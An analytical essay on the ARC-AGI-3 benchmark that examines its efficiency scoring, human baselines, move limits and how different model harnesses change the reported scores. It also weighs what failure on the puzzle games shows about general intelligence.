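The efficiency score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the current rule. For each level that the agent finishes:

Level score = (human baseline moves / agent's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among first-time players who finished it. If an even number of players finished, the baseline is the larger of the two middle counts. Any input that affects the game counts as a move. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that this includes restarting the level. Reasoning and using outside tools do not count.

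A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, and each level's weight is its number:

Game score = Σ (level number × level score) / Σ (level number)

This cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent finishes the first four:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Ratio | Ratio squared | Weight × ratio squared |
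|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.03 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 26.9%. It finished 80% of the levels, but it missed the one with the greatest weight, so the finished levels make up 66.7% of the total weight. Counting efficiency without squaring it would reduce that to 40.7%, and squaring reduces it to 26.9%.

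In one run on the public games, Banwait's agent finished 143 of the 183 levels, or 78%. It matched or beat the human baseline on about two-thirds of the levels it finished, yet it scored 59.4%.

ARC Prize gives later levels more weight because an agent can get through the first ones with little exploration or by luck. It scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. People need fewer than five moves for the first level of vc33 and about 50 for the sixth, so the first level would barely affect a total for the whole game.

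The technical paper's text caps the score for a level at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's documentation limits the level score itself to 1.15. Han and colleagues, who used the official scoring program, also describe squaring the ratio before applying the cap, so 115% appears to be correct. An agent that easily beats the baseline on four levels of a five-level game but takes twice as many moves as people on the last would score 85% under the official rule and 96.5% under the printed formula.

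An AI can score 100% on a game without matching median human efficiency on every level, because a level score above 100% can make up for a slow level elsewhere in the same game. ARC Prize's statement that 100% means the AI beat every level at or above that efficiency is therefore not quite right. If an agent scores 115% on the first four of five levels, it can take nearly 20% more moves than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% on the game. But it must finish every level. *Witness* (2026), which uses the same rule for a different set of puzzles, explains that fast play can never compensate for an unsolved level.

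The formula can also be used to estimate an average person's score, which ARC Prize's summaries leave out. momom2, a critic on LessWrong, used the technical paper's graphs and help from Claude to estimate it at 40 to 80%. The top of that range looks too high. Five of the public games had ten attempts each, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each player finished. Even if every player had matched the baseline on every level they finished, the average score would have been only 67%. People also finished these five games more often than the other public games.

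### Is squaring justified?

ARC Prize's scoring rule for the 2025 trial did not square the ratio. ARC Prize (2026) added the squaring and the level weights in a software update on March 9, 2026, about two weeks before the launch. Without squaring, an agent that takes twice as many moves as a person would keep half the credit, which ARC Prize considered too much. Squaring also leaves very little credit for brute force.

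Critics such as momom2 think that squaring makes the score informative only for systems close to human performance. They also think that ARC Prize chose its measures to guarantee high scores for humans and low scores for AI. momom2 calls the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", which normally means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.

The headline comparison was misleading, but squaring can't be the reason that models scored so badly. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, so the ratio on a finished level is at least 0.2, and squaring it reduces the credit by a factor of five at most. The revised technical paper gives 0.5% as the best score at launch, which would have been no more than 2.5% without squaring. Even if every finished level had earned full credit regardless of the number of moves, the score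 would have been no more than 12.5%.

A better objection to squaring is that it rewards uneven performance. For example, two levels might have equal weights and baselines of 30 moves. Agent A takes 45 moves on each, while agent B takes 30 on one and 120 on the other. Without squaring, A wins 66.7% to 62.5%, but with squaring, B wins 53.1% to 44.4%. It seems odd for a test of general intelligence to give the less consistent agent a higher score.

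ARC Prize says that Success weighted by Path Length, a measure from robot navigation, inspired its formula. That measure also rewards efficiency, but it uses the plain ratio, so it isn't a precedent for squaring. The square is a judgement about how much inefficiency should matter. It makes little difference near 0% or 100%, but when comparing scores in the middle of the range, it helps to look at how many levels each system finished as well.

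### Which humans set the baseline

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among first-time players, which excluded one unusually good run but was still demanding. ARC Prize then found at least one level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. Against such a strict baseline, one unlucky choice could dominate a player's score. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median on April 14 and raised the cap from 100% to 115%.

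The choice of baseline can change a level score. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 moves, and an agent takes 60. The agent scores 16% against the second-best player and 25% against the median. But ARC Prize says the two changes together raised human and AI scores by only about half a percentage point. ARC Prize also updated several games on the same day, so earlier and later results are not strictly comparable. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) leaves results from the 2025 trial out of its comparisons partly for this reason.

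The change answers most of the objection on easy levels, where nearly everyone contributes to the median. It helps much less on hard ones, because people who never finished a level don't count towards its baseline. Only 2 of the 14 people who tried bp35 finished its last level, so the slower of those two sets the baseline. An agent that matches it has done better than the 12 people who didn't finish. A baseline set by so few people is also noisy, and squaring magnifies the noise. If the slower person had taken 20% fewer moves, every agent that was slower than both of them would lose 36% of its credit for the level.

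A strict baseline makes a low score less informative, because a system could score well below 100% while playing as well as most people. This problem does not affect high scores.

### Stopping at five times the human count

ARC Prize stops agents at five times the baseline number of moves because a full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It argues that the cutoff barely affects scores, because an agent that needed more moves would earn less than 4% for the level anyway.

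This is correct for a single level, but an agent has to finish each level to reach the next. Suppose the agent in the example above needs 51 moves to finish level one, where the baseline is 10, and would then play as efficiently as people on the other four. It would score 93.6% without the limit, but the limit stops it before it finishes level one, so it scores zero.

The move limit is especially tight on short first levels, where players have to discover how a game works. It allows fewer than 25 moves on the first level of vc33. The people in the study had a time limit but no limit on moves, and ARC Prize counted a session as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 moves.

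In its later analysis of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. So a model that understands a game late might do well on the remaining levels if it could reach them. The cost is a reasonable excuse for some limit, but a limit on the whole game would be fairer than one on each level.

Developers often obtain their reported scores for the public games under different conditions. *Kepler* (2026), for example, reports scores from replays without this limit and warns readers not to treat them as official results.

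### Counting moves but not thinking

ARC Prize measures efficiency in moves rather than time, computation or data, because moves can be counted the same way for people and machines and measure how much experience of the game a player needed. Using fewer moves also means taking fewer risks in games where a wrong move can be fatal. In the 2025 trial, one program finished 13 levels in 109,108 moves and scored 6.71%, while another finished only 5 levels but used 11,890 moves and scored 8.04%.

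However, this penalises brute force only when it happens inside the game. Banwait's agent writes search programs in Python, uses them to find a solution, then plays a whole series of moves at once. The search may examine a huge number of positions, but none of them count towards the score. The score can still be defended as a measure of learning rules, because such a search works only if the agent has already learned the rules from moves that do count. But the score also includes the moves a player uses to carry out a plan, and a computer can save many of those by searching further ahead than any person could. Astra used about half as many moves per level as the human baseline in one of its runs, and the score alone doesn't show how much of that came from faster learning and how much from better planning.

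Thinking time creates a similar problem. ARC Prize gave people and models the same brief instruction to win the game, without mentioning saving moves. But people had a 90-minute session and earned $5 for each game they solved, so they had a reason to save time but not moves. Pressing a key to see what it does is often quicker than working that out in advance. If people had expected a reward for using fewer moves, they would probably have stopped to think more often, and the baseline would have been harder to beat. This objection holds, and unlike the others, it suggests that the score is too high for machines that think for a long time before each move.

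ARC Prize answers the objection about computation by reporting cost separately. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against what it cost to run. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, plus the bonuses.

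## Whether the score belongs to the model or to the software around it

ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves, but a language model never plays alone. It takes in text or images and produces text, and it remembers nothing from one request to the next unless other software, called the harness, sends the information again. Every score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. The fifth step of the inference, that the harness did not supply the part that mattered, depends on exactly what the harness does.

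### Between one move and the next

With ARC Prize's standard harness, a turn goes roughly like this. The harness writes out the new board as a grid of numbers, adds it to the record of the game so far, and sends the record to the model with a brief instruction to win. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends with a move. The harness plays that move and adds the reply to the record, but discards the private reasoning.

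The model can still leave itself notes. The instructions in *ARC-AGI-3* include the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so the model can read anything it wrote next to one move when it chooses the following one. ARC Prize gives it no tools, but acknowledges that a company could be running tools behind its own interface, where outsiders can't see them.

The standard harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 boards. People need about 50 moves for one level of the game vc33, so the harness could drop the start of a level before a model finished it.

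ARC Prize's other harness, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own interface. Unlike the first harness, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, the adapter summarizes it (developers call this compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize describes the adapter as adding no information about the games.

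### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize scores commercial models on the 55 semi-private games. At launch in March 2026, all four models it tested scored below 1%. In the revised technical paper, Claude Opus 4.6 has 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The scores then rose as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
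| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The separate scores for each harness for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's end-of-year results. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the higher scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, and lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. Fable's standard score was 81.2%, so the 97.72% presumably came from an adapter.

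The standard harness changed over time. When ARC Prize published the June result in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it also rewrote the instructions to explicitly invite the model to carry notes forward. That probably helped later models a little, since the original wording left them to work out for themselves that notes were possible. Other testing conditions varied too. ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort because it had little time before the release (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

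Still, most of the progress came from the change of model, not harness. Going from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score by 55 points with the standard harness. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37.

The widely quoted comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% changes both the model and the software around it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

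The choice of harness also changes which model appears to learn new games better. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and loses by about 2 with the adapter, assuming its 97.7% came from one. The 2-point gap means little because the adapter scores are so close to the maximum, and the standard scores may mostly reflect how well each model writes notes for itself.

Low scores are now harder to interpret as well. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are level on ARC-AGI-1 and about 2 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but they score 72.4% and 2.6% respectively on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may be a real difference in how well they explore, but if only one of them kept its reasoning between moves, some of it is a difference in memory.

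### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI started looking into the harness because Sol's low score puzzled its researchers. Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics, yet it made little progress in these small puzzle games. When the researchers read Sol's attempts, they saw that it spent a long time on every move. They concluded that Sol was working out the game again each turn, because it could see its past moves and notes but not the reasoning behind them.

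OpenAI then ran Sol on the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that compresses old history. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, the new settings narrowed the gap between Sol and the average tester from about 35 percentage points to about 10.

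This study changed two settings but not the model, so at least 25 of the points Sol was missing had nothing to do with its ability to work out a game. Sol's new score of 38.3% was on the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% was on the semi-private ones, which are harder, so The Decoder overstated the result when it reported that Sol had beaten Opus 5. With the standard harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as much on the public set as on the semi-private set. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5.

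Opus 5 may also have had an advantage, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two official scores were not fully comparable either.

### 96.7% with reasoning switched off

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks privately before it replies. These are four of them, on the semi-private games, with costs to the nearest $100:

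| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More thinking raised the score a great deal with the standard harness but made no consistent difference with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work the game out repeatedly, and thinking harder each time partly makes up for that, while a model that keeps its reasoning needs to work the game out only once. More thinking also lowered the cost in both cases because, as ARC Prize explains, Astra then needed fewer moves.

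Constantin reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, 34 points more than its best score with the standard harness. Constantin concludes that the software around the model mattered more than its reasoning effort.

That is true of this comparison, but it is easy to misread. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning at all, the adapter had almost no reasoning to preserve, so preserved reasoning can't explain the 96.7%. The most likely explanation is that, with the adapter, Astra's early discoveries survived in summaries instead of dropping out of the history. Astra may also have reasoned in its visible replies, as models often do when they can't reason privately, and the harness would have kept those too. Either way, the harness kept results that the model had produced.

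The score depended on the model as well as the harness. Astra needed a memory to reach 99.9%, but Sol, an older model, had much the same help in OpenAI's study, including a memory, and scored 38.3% on the easier games. If the harness had solved the games, Sol should have done nearly as well as Astra. Constantin's headline, that the number came from a harness and not the model, is therefore wrong.

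Astra solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning level with both harnesses. On these, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) and were about 3.7 times as fast. Forgetting seems to have made Astra repeat a lot of work even when it finished the game.

### The Duke harness

Harnesses can do much more than remember, and in the extreme case a harness needs no model. ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. It did this to show why it never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

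Some harnesses fall between a plain memory and a recording of the answers. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired outside researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, the rest of which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets the model write and run Python code to search its own history. The model can find every move after which a certain block changed colour, for example, without rereading dozens of boards. With this harness, the model needed about as few moves as people do on the three games the team knew.

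On a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's harness. On the game bp35, it scored 0% both with and without it. ARC Prize concluded from these results that specially engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards AGI, because success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

These two games are an odd choice of evidence for that conclusion. Neither was among the three that the Duke team worked with, so the harness carried over almost perfectly to at least one unfamiliar game, tr87. The other, bp35, may simply have been too hard for Opus 4.6, however well it could search its notes. Far fewer people finished bp35 than tr87, and Opus 4.6 was a weak player by later standards.

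ARC Prize reports that the harness's results were sharply divided across the games, so it was unreliable. But being able to search a complete record of past actions would help with nearly any long task, so it doesn't seem specific to puzzle games. ARC Prize now seems to see value in the idea, at least as research. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, the lead researcher on the Duke harness, and co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition for giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code.

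### Writing the rules down as a program

Schema, a harness that Impossible Research and academic collaborators released in July 2026, gives the model a method for learning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues compare the method to physics in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model must first decide what the coloured cells represent, for example that a group of blue cells is one object with a position. Then it writes a program that predicts how each move changes those objects, and checks the program against what has happened in the game so far.

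Suppose the first draft of the program for a maze game has the rule "the right key moves the blue block one step right". If the record contains a move on which the block stayed put, the program fails the check, and the model might add a rule that black cells are walls. Once the program reproduces everything in the record, the model can test plans inside it. It can try a thousand moves there without affecting its score, because only moves in the real game count. When a real move has an unexpected result, the model repairs the program.

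Writing a program helps with more than memory. A program makes an exact prediction that the next move can contradict, while a note such as "the block seems to move right" can remain vaguely true for a long time. The computer also works out the consequences of a long chain of moves, so the model no longer has to predict them correctly itself.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.0%. For these figures, Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8 or giving Sol more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Scores vary from run to run, so keeping the better of two raises the total even if the second attempt is no better on average. But this effect can hardly account for a rise from 13.3%.

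Together with the image-based tests by Han and colleagues, this gives five scores for Sol on the same 25 public games:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and history compressed | 38.3% |
| Standard harness with pictures in place of numbers | 47.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |
| Han and colleagues' full harness | 99.0% |

No single one of these is Sol's real score, but the table suggests where Sol fell short. Sol scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning, and did far better when a harness also organised its work. GPT-6 Astra apparently didn't need that help. ARC Prize observed that Astra, without such a harness prompting it, described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the board and planning moves. This is much of what Schema makes other models do.

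Later work suggests that a harness needs less of this guidance than Schema provides. Strands Agents, a general toolkit for building AI agents, reports 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, presumably on the public games, the only ones outsiders can run freely. In that setup, the model writes its next few moves to a file, a simple program plays them and logs the results, and the model reads whatever parts of the log it needs. The research behind it found that harnesses with this kind of searchable log matched the scores of Schema and a similar harness while using a sixth to a quarter of the tokens. Tufa Labs, which competed for the ARC Prize with a small offline model, found that hand-made tools hurt performance, according to ARC Prize.

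### What should count as help

ARC Prize argues for a bare harness because its human players could solve the games with no training, briefing or tools. In its view, a machine with general intelligence should be able to do the same, and a system that engineers must prepare for each new kind of problem has not shown that it can handle new problems. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that if people who know the games write the strategy into the harness, the score partly measures their intelligence.

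OpenAI argues that the standard harness put its models at a disadvantage by discarding their reasoning after every key press. The models are trained to build on their earlier reasoning, and they keep it when people use them in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A decent reply in ARC Prize's defense is that the standard harness doesn't erase everything, because the model can keep notes. A clever person with no memory and a good notebook could get quite far, and a generally intelligent system should recognize that it needs to take notes. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with notes alone.

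But the people who set the baseline remembered what they had tried and why, and nobody has measured how they would have done with only notes. Comparing them with a model that relies on notes measures note-taking under strange conditions as well as learning. The adapter gives the fairer comparison of how quickly a machine and a person learn a game.

ARC Prize's own principle supports the same conclusion, because it objects to help that is specific to the task, and a memory isn't. François Chollet accepted this soon after OpenAI published its study. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" while allowing general settings that are "available to all API users", meaning everyone who uses the company's developer interface. He called the differences between developers' settings a potential problem for comparisons, but thought they were acceptable if developers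 clearly reported the settings and the cost. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both harnesses.

The distinction between general memory and game-specific strategy supports OpenAI on the score that people argued about, because Astra's 99.9% involved no advice on how to play. It supports ARC Prize on most of the striking results from outside developers. The clearest example is *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), in which Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash model scored 96.4% after reading game manuals written by GPT-5.6. This shows that Gemini can follow a good manual, but GPT-5.6 had already done most of the learning that the benchmark is supposed to test.

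Schema is harder to classify. It contains no rules for any particular game, and writing a program to explain observations is a legitimate general method. But the method works so well here because every ARC-AGI-3 game is a short program in which a given move always has the same effect. The same instructions would be much less useful for running a shop or calming an angry customer. By Chollet's rule, a method chosen because it suits the benchmark should not count, even if it includes no rules for individual games.

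People sometimes disagree about whether a harness is specific to a benchmark. Symbolica, an AI company, used one in which a coordinating model sends other models to play the game and report back in short summaries, but never interacts with the game directly. In lairv's *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, a commenter relayed the developers' view that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes another borderline case, a harness that stores memories, writes reusable skills and rewrites its own instructions. It was first used on Pokémon games, without any hand-made tools, and its developers then prepared a version for ARC-AGI-3.

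A practical way to settle such cases would be to test the harness, unchanged, on a different kind of task. If it also helps a model learn an unfamiliar piece of office software, it is general in the relevant sense, but if it helps only with coloured grids, its designers supplied part of the answer.

The boundary between the model and the software around it is also shifting. ARC Prize expects companies to build the most general ideas from outside harnesses into their own products. Its precedent is telling a model to reason step by step, which began as a trick that outsiders used on GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into o1, its first reasoning model. Once a technique is built in, ARC Prize can no longer test the model without it. Because ARC Prize tests models through the companies' interfaces, the scores it reports for them already reflect the model plus whatever the company has put around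 it.

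## What failure at one contrived game shows

If a score reflects both a model and its harness, so does a failure. This complicates one of the main uses of these games, showing what AI systems still lack. The argument is that ordinary people can work out such a game the first time they see it and an AI system can't, so the system must lack something general that people have.

### The residual gap

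ARC Prize says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. While still developing the games, it wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." In April 2026, it called its human test results "the receipt" for the claim that AGI had not arrived. In a 2025 talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Measuring AGI Through Games No One Has Seen Before*, Greg Kamradt defended measuring the gap against people, saying they are the only known example of general intelligence.

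Supporters of this argument don't usually think success proves the opposite. A reader's comment under Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay, compares the test to Karl Popper's account of science, in which a single counterexample can refute a theory but no amount of evidence can prove it. People argued the same way in April 2025, when they took the OpenAI o3 model's score of about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 as clear evidence that the best models were far from general intelligence.

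The swan argument works only if every generally intelligent system could play the games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which seems to guarantee this. But a blind person would fail that standard if we applied it literally, because they couldn't see the grid. Nobody would accept that result, so the definition needs an exception for failures caused by being unable to see. We therefore need to know why a player failed before we can count the failure as evidence against general intelligence.

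Failing one game can't show that a system lacks general intelligence, because people often fail too. They finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, and Kamradt told Scientific American that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2. The results from March 2026 were striking because leading models made almost no progress in nearly all the games.

Results on ARC-AGI-2 are also a reason for caution. In the same interview, Kamradt said that o3 lacked "a human's power to generalize". By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on that benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 90%, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Later models had therefore gained the abilities o3 lacked for the older puzzles, but still did poorly on the games. ARC Prize would say that it had found another gap, but o3's failure could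 also have been weaker evidence about general ability than it seemed.

### A theorem and a score of 7.8%

GPT-5.6 Sol is the hardest case for the argument from failure. In July 2026, the month of its 7.8% score, OpenAI announced that Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. The conjecture was that if no single line's removal would disconnect part of a graph, you can choose a collection of loops that uses every line exactly twice. Most news reports called the problem 50 years old, but *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1987 letter from the mathematician Bill Tutte that shows it is at least 80 years old.

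The proof is short. Geelen (2026) explains in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* that it is enough to give each line two colours so that every colour appears an even number of times at each dot. The lines of each colour then split into loops, and every line is in two loops because it has two colours. Jaeger had already shown that you can label each line of any bridgeless graph with three bits, not all zero, so that the labels cancel out at every dot. The new proof uses linear algebra to turn those labels into colours.

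Sol did this, yet it was very bad at small puzzle games. The games may have nothing to do with general ability, Sol's ability may be very uneven, or the test may not have revealed what Sol could do.

The two tasks were set up very differently. OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* defines every term and states exactly what the model has to prove, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt also told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. A failed approach carried no penalty, and one correct proof was enough. In the games, a single model played without tools, and every wasted move lowered its official score, which was averaged over 55 games.

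ARC Prize reported that Sol nearly always worked out a game's mechanics but failed later, at planning and carrying out the plan. In a passage Alberto quotes, ARC Prize wrote that "the model can't compose what it's learned into a working plan". But proving a theorem consists largely of composing known facts into a working argument, so Sol can't have lacked that ability in general. More likely, Sol lost its plans when the standard harness deleted its private reasoning, since better memory settings nearly tripled its score on the public games.

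Still, the test conditions don't explain everything. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% under much the same conditions, so Sol was better at the games than its predecessor. Even with the better memory settings, Sol trailed OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. But that estimate was only 48% on the public games, so the original gap was smaller than Alberto thought when he wrote that humans reliably score above 90%.

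*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models depend on knowledge of a field and an exact way to check their answers, which could explain the unevenness. Graph theory has a large literature and checkable proofs, while a new game has neither. The paper adds that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge in this way, but that overstates the difference, since most people can't prove theorems in graph theory.

Sol's other results don't fit this explanation neatly. OpenAI reports that Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, and the cards' effects are written on them, so it was much less unfamiliar than ARC-AGI-3. Even so, Sol could handle at least some new games when it had better tools and a clear goal. The test conditions seem to account for a large part of the 7.8%, and uneven ability for much of the rest.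 The contrast is only weak evidence that the games are irrelevant, because losing track of a plan would ruin almost any long piece of work.

### How far a failure should change our minds

The effect of a bad test can be worked out with some arithmetic. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose we start with even odds that a system has some general ability. A system without it fails the game 95% of the time, and a system with it fails 5% of the time. If the system fails, the chance that it lacks the ability is:

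0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

Now suppose the harness supports memory so poorly that even a capable system fails 60% of the time. The same failure gives:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

The system performed exactly as before, but we learned much less from it. Strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, changes the answer again. The last column of this table starts with only a 10% chance that the ability is missing:

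| How often a capable system fails | Chance the ability is missing, from even odds | Chance the ability is missing, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (good harness) | 95% | 68% |
| 32.5% (harness equally likely to be good or bad) | 75% | 25% |
| 60% (bad harness) | 61% | 15% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for a new benchmark, since nobody yet knows how much the harness matters.

Failing dozens of games may not settle the question, because the same memory problem could cause all the failures. With the bad harness, five independent failures would move even odds to 91%. But in the extreme case, where the memory problem ruins every game or none, the other failures add almost nothing to the first.

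Fixing the suspected problem and running the test again is much more useful. If the system still fails with a good harness, the chance that it lacks the ability rises from 61% to 97%. If it succeeds, the chance falls to 8%. Sol's rerun was less decisive than either result because its score rose a lot but stayed well below 100%.

### What the replays show

A score near zero can also have several causes. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays to find out why the two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

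The most common problem was that a model identified a key's effect but never worked out its purpose. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container towards the right spot and then pour. Both models also mistook games for familiar ones, as Kamradt had described.

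Winning a level sometimes hurt later play. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves even though it misinterpreted a click as teleporting the active character. That level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered many theories, often including the right one, and committed to none. These problems are almost opposite, so a fix for one could make the other worse. The comparison is a little shaky because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, and ARC Prize had to use a different testing mode to see it. The standard harness may also have encouraged both problems, because a model that can see its earlier conclusion but not the reasoning behind it has less basis for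 deciding whether to trust that conclusion.

### Pokémon and NetHack

Long commercial games are a useful second case because nobody designed them to be hard for AI, and models' training data includes a great deal about them. In *Pokémon Red*, the player explores a map, catches creatures and beats a series of trainers. If a model fails at the game, the cause can't be that the goal was unknown.

Early results depended heavily on help. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third of eight gyms, and an AI playing on the same livestream once spent three days stuck in one city. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to *Pokémon Red*, in 406 hours. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that the model's harness read information from the game's memory, recorded every explored tile and had a special tool for boulder puzzles. Later that year, GPT-5 finished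 *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that such runs used different games, harnesses and ways of counting, so nobody could tell how much of the success was due to the models. They ran a contest on the opening part of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym leader. No leading model made much progress without an elaborate harness. With the organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, and ordinary human players took 1 hour 22 minutes.

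By July 2026, some models no longer needed most of this help. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation tools. Sol also finished it with a vision-only harness. Anyone who concluded in 2025 that language models lacked something essential for long games would have had to revise that view within about a year.

The obstacles were fairly specific. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), a blogger who studied nine public Pokémon harnesses found that many read the player's coordinates from the game's memory because models could not reliably tell walls from floor by looking.

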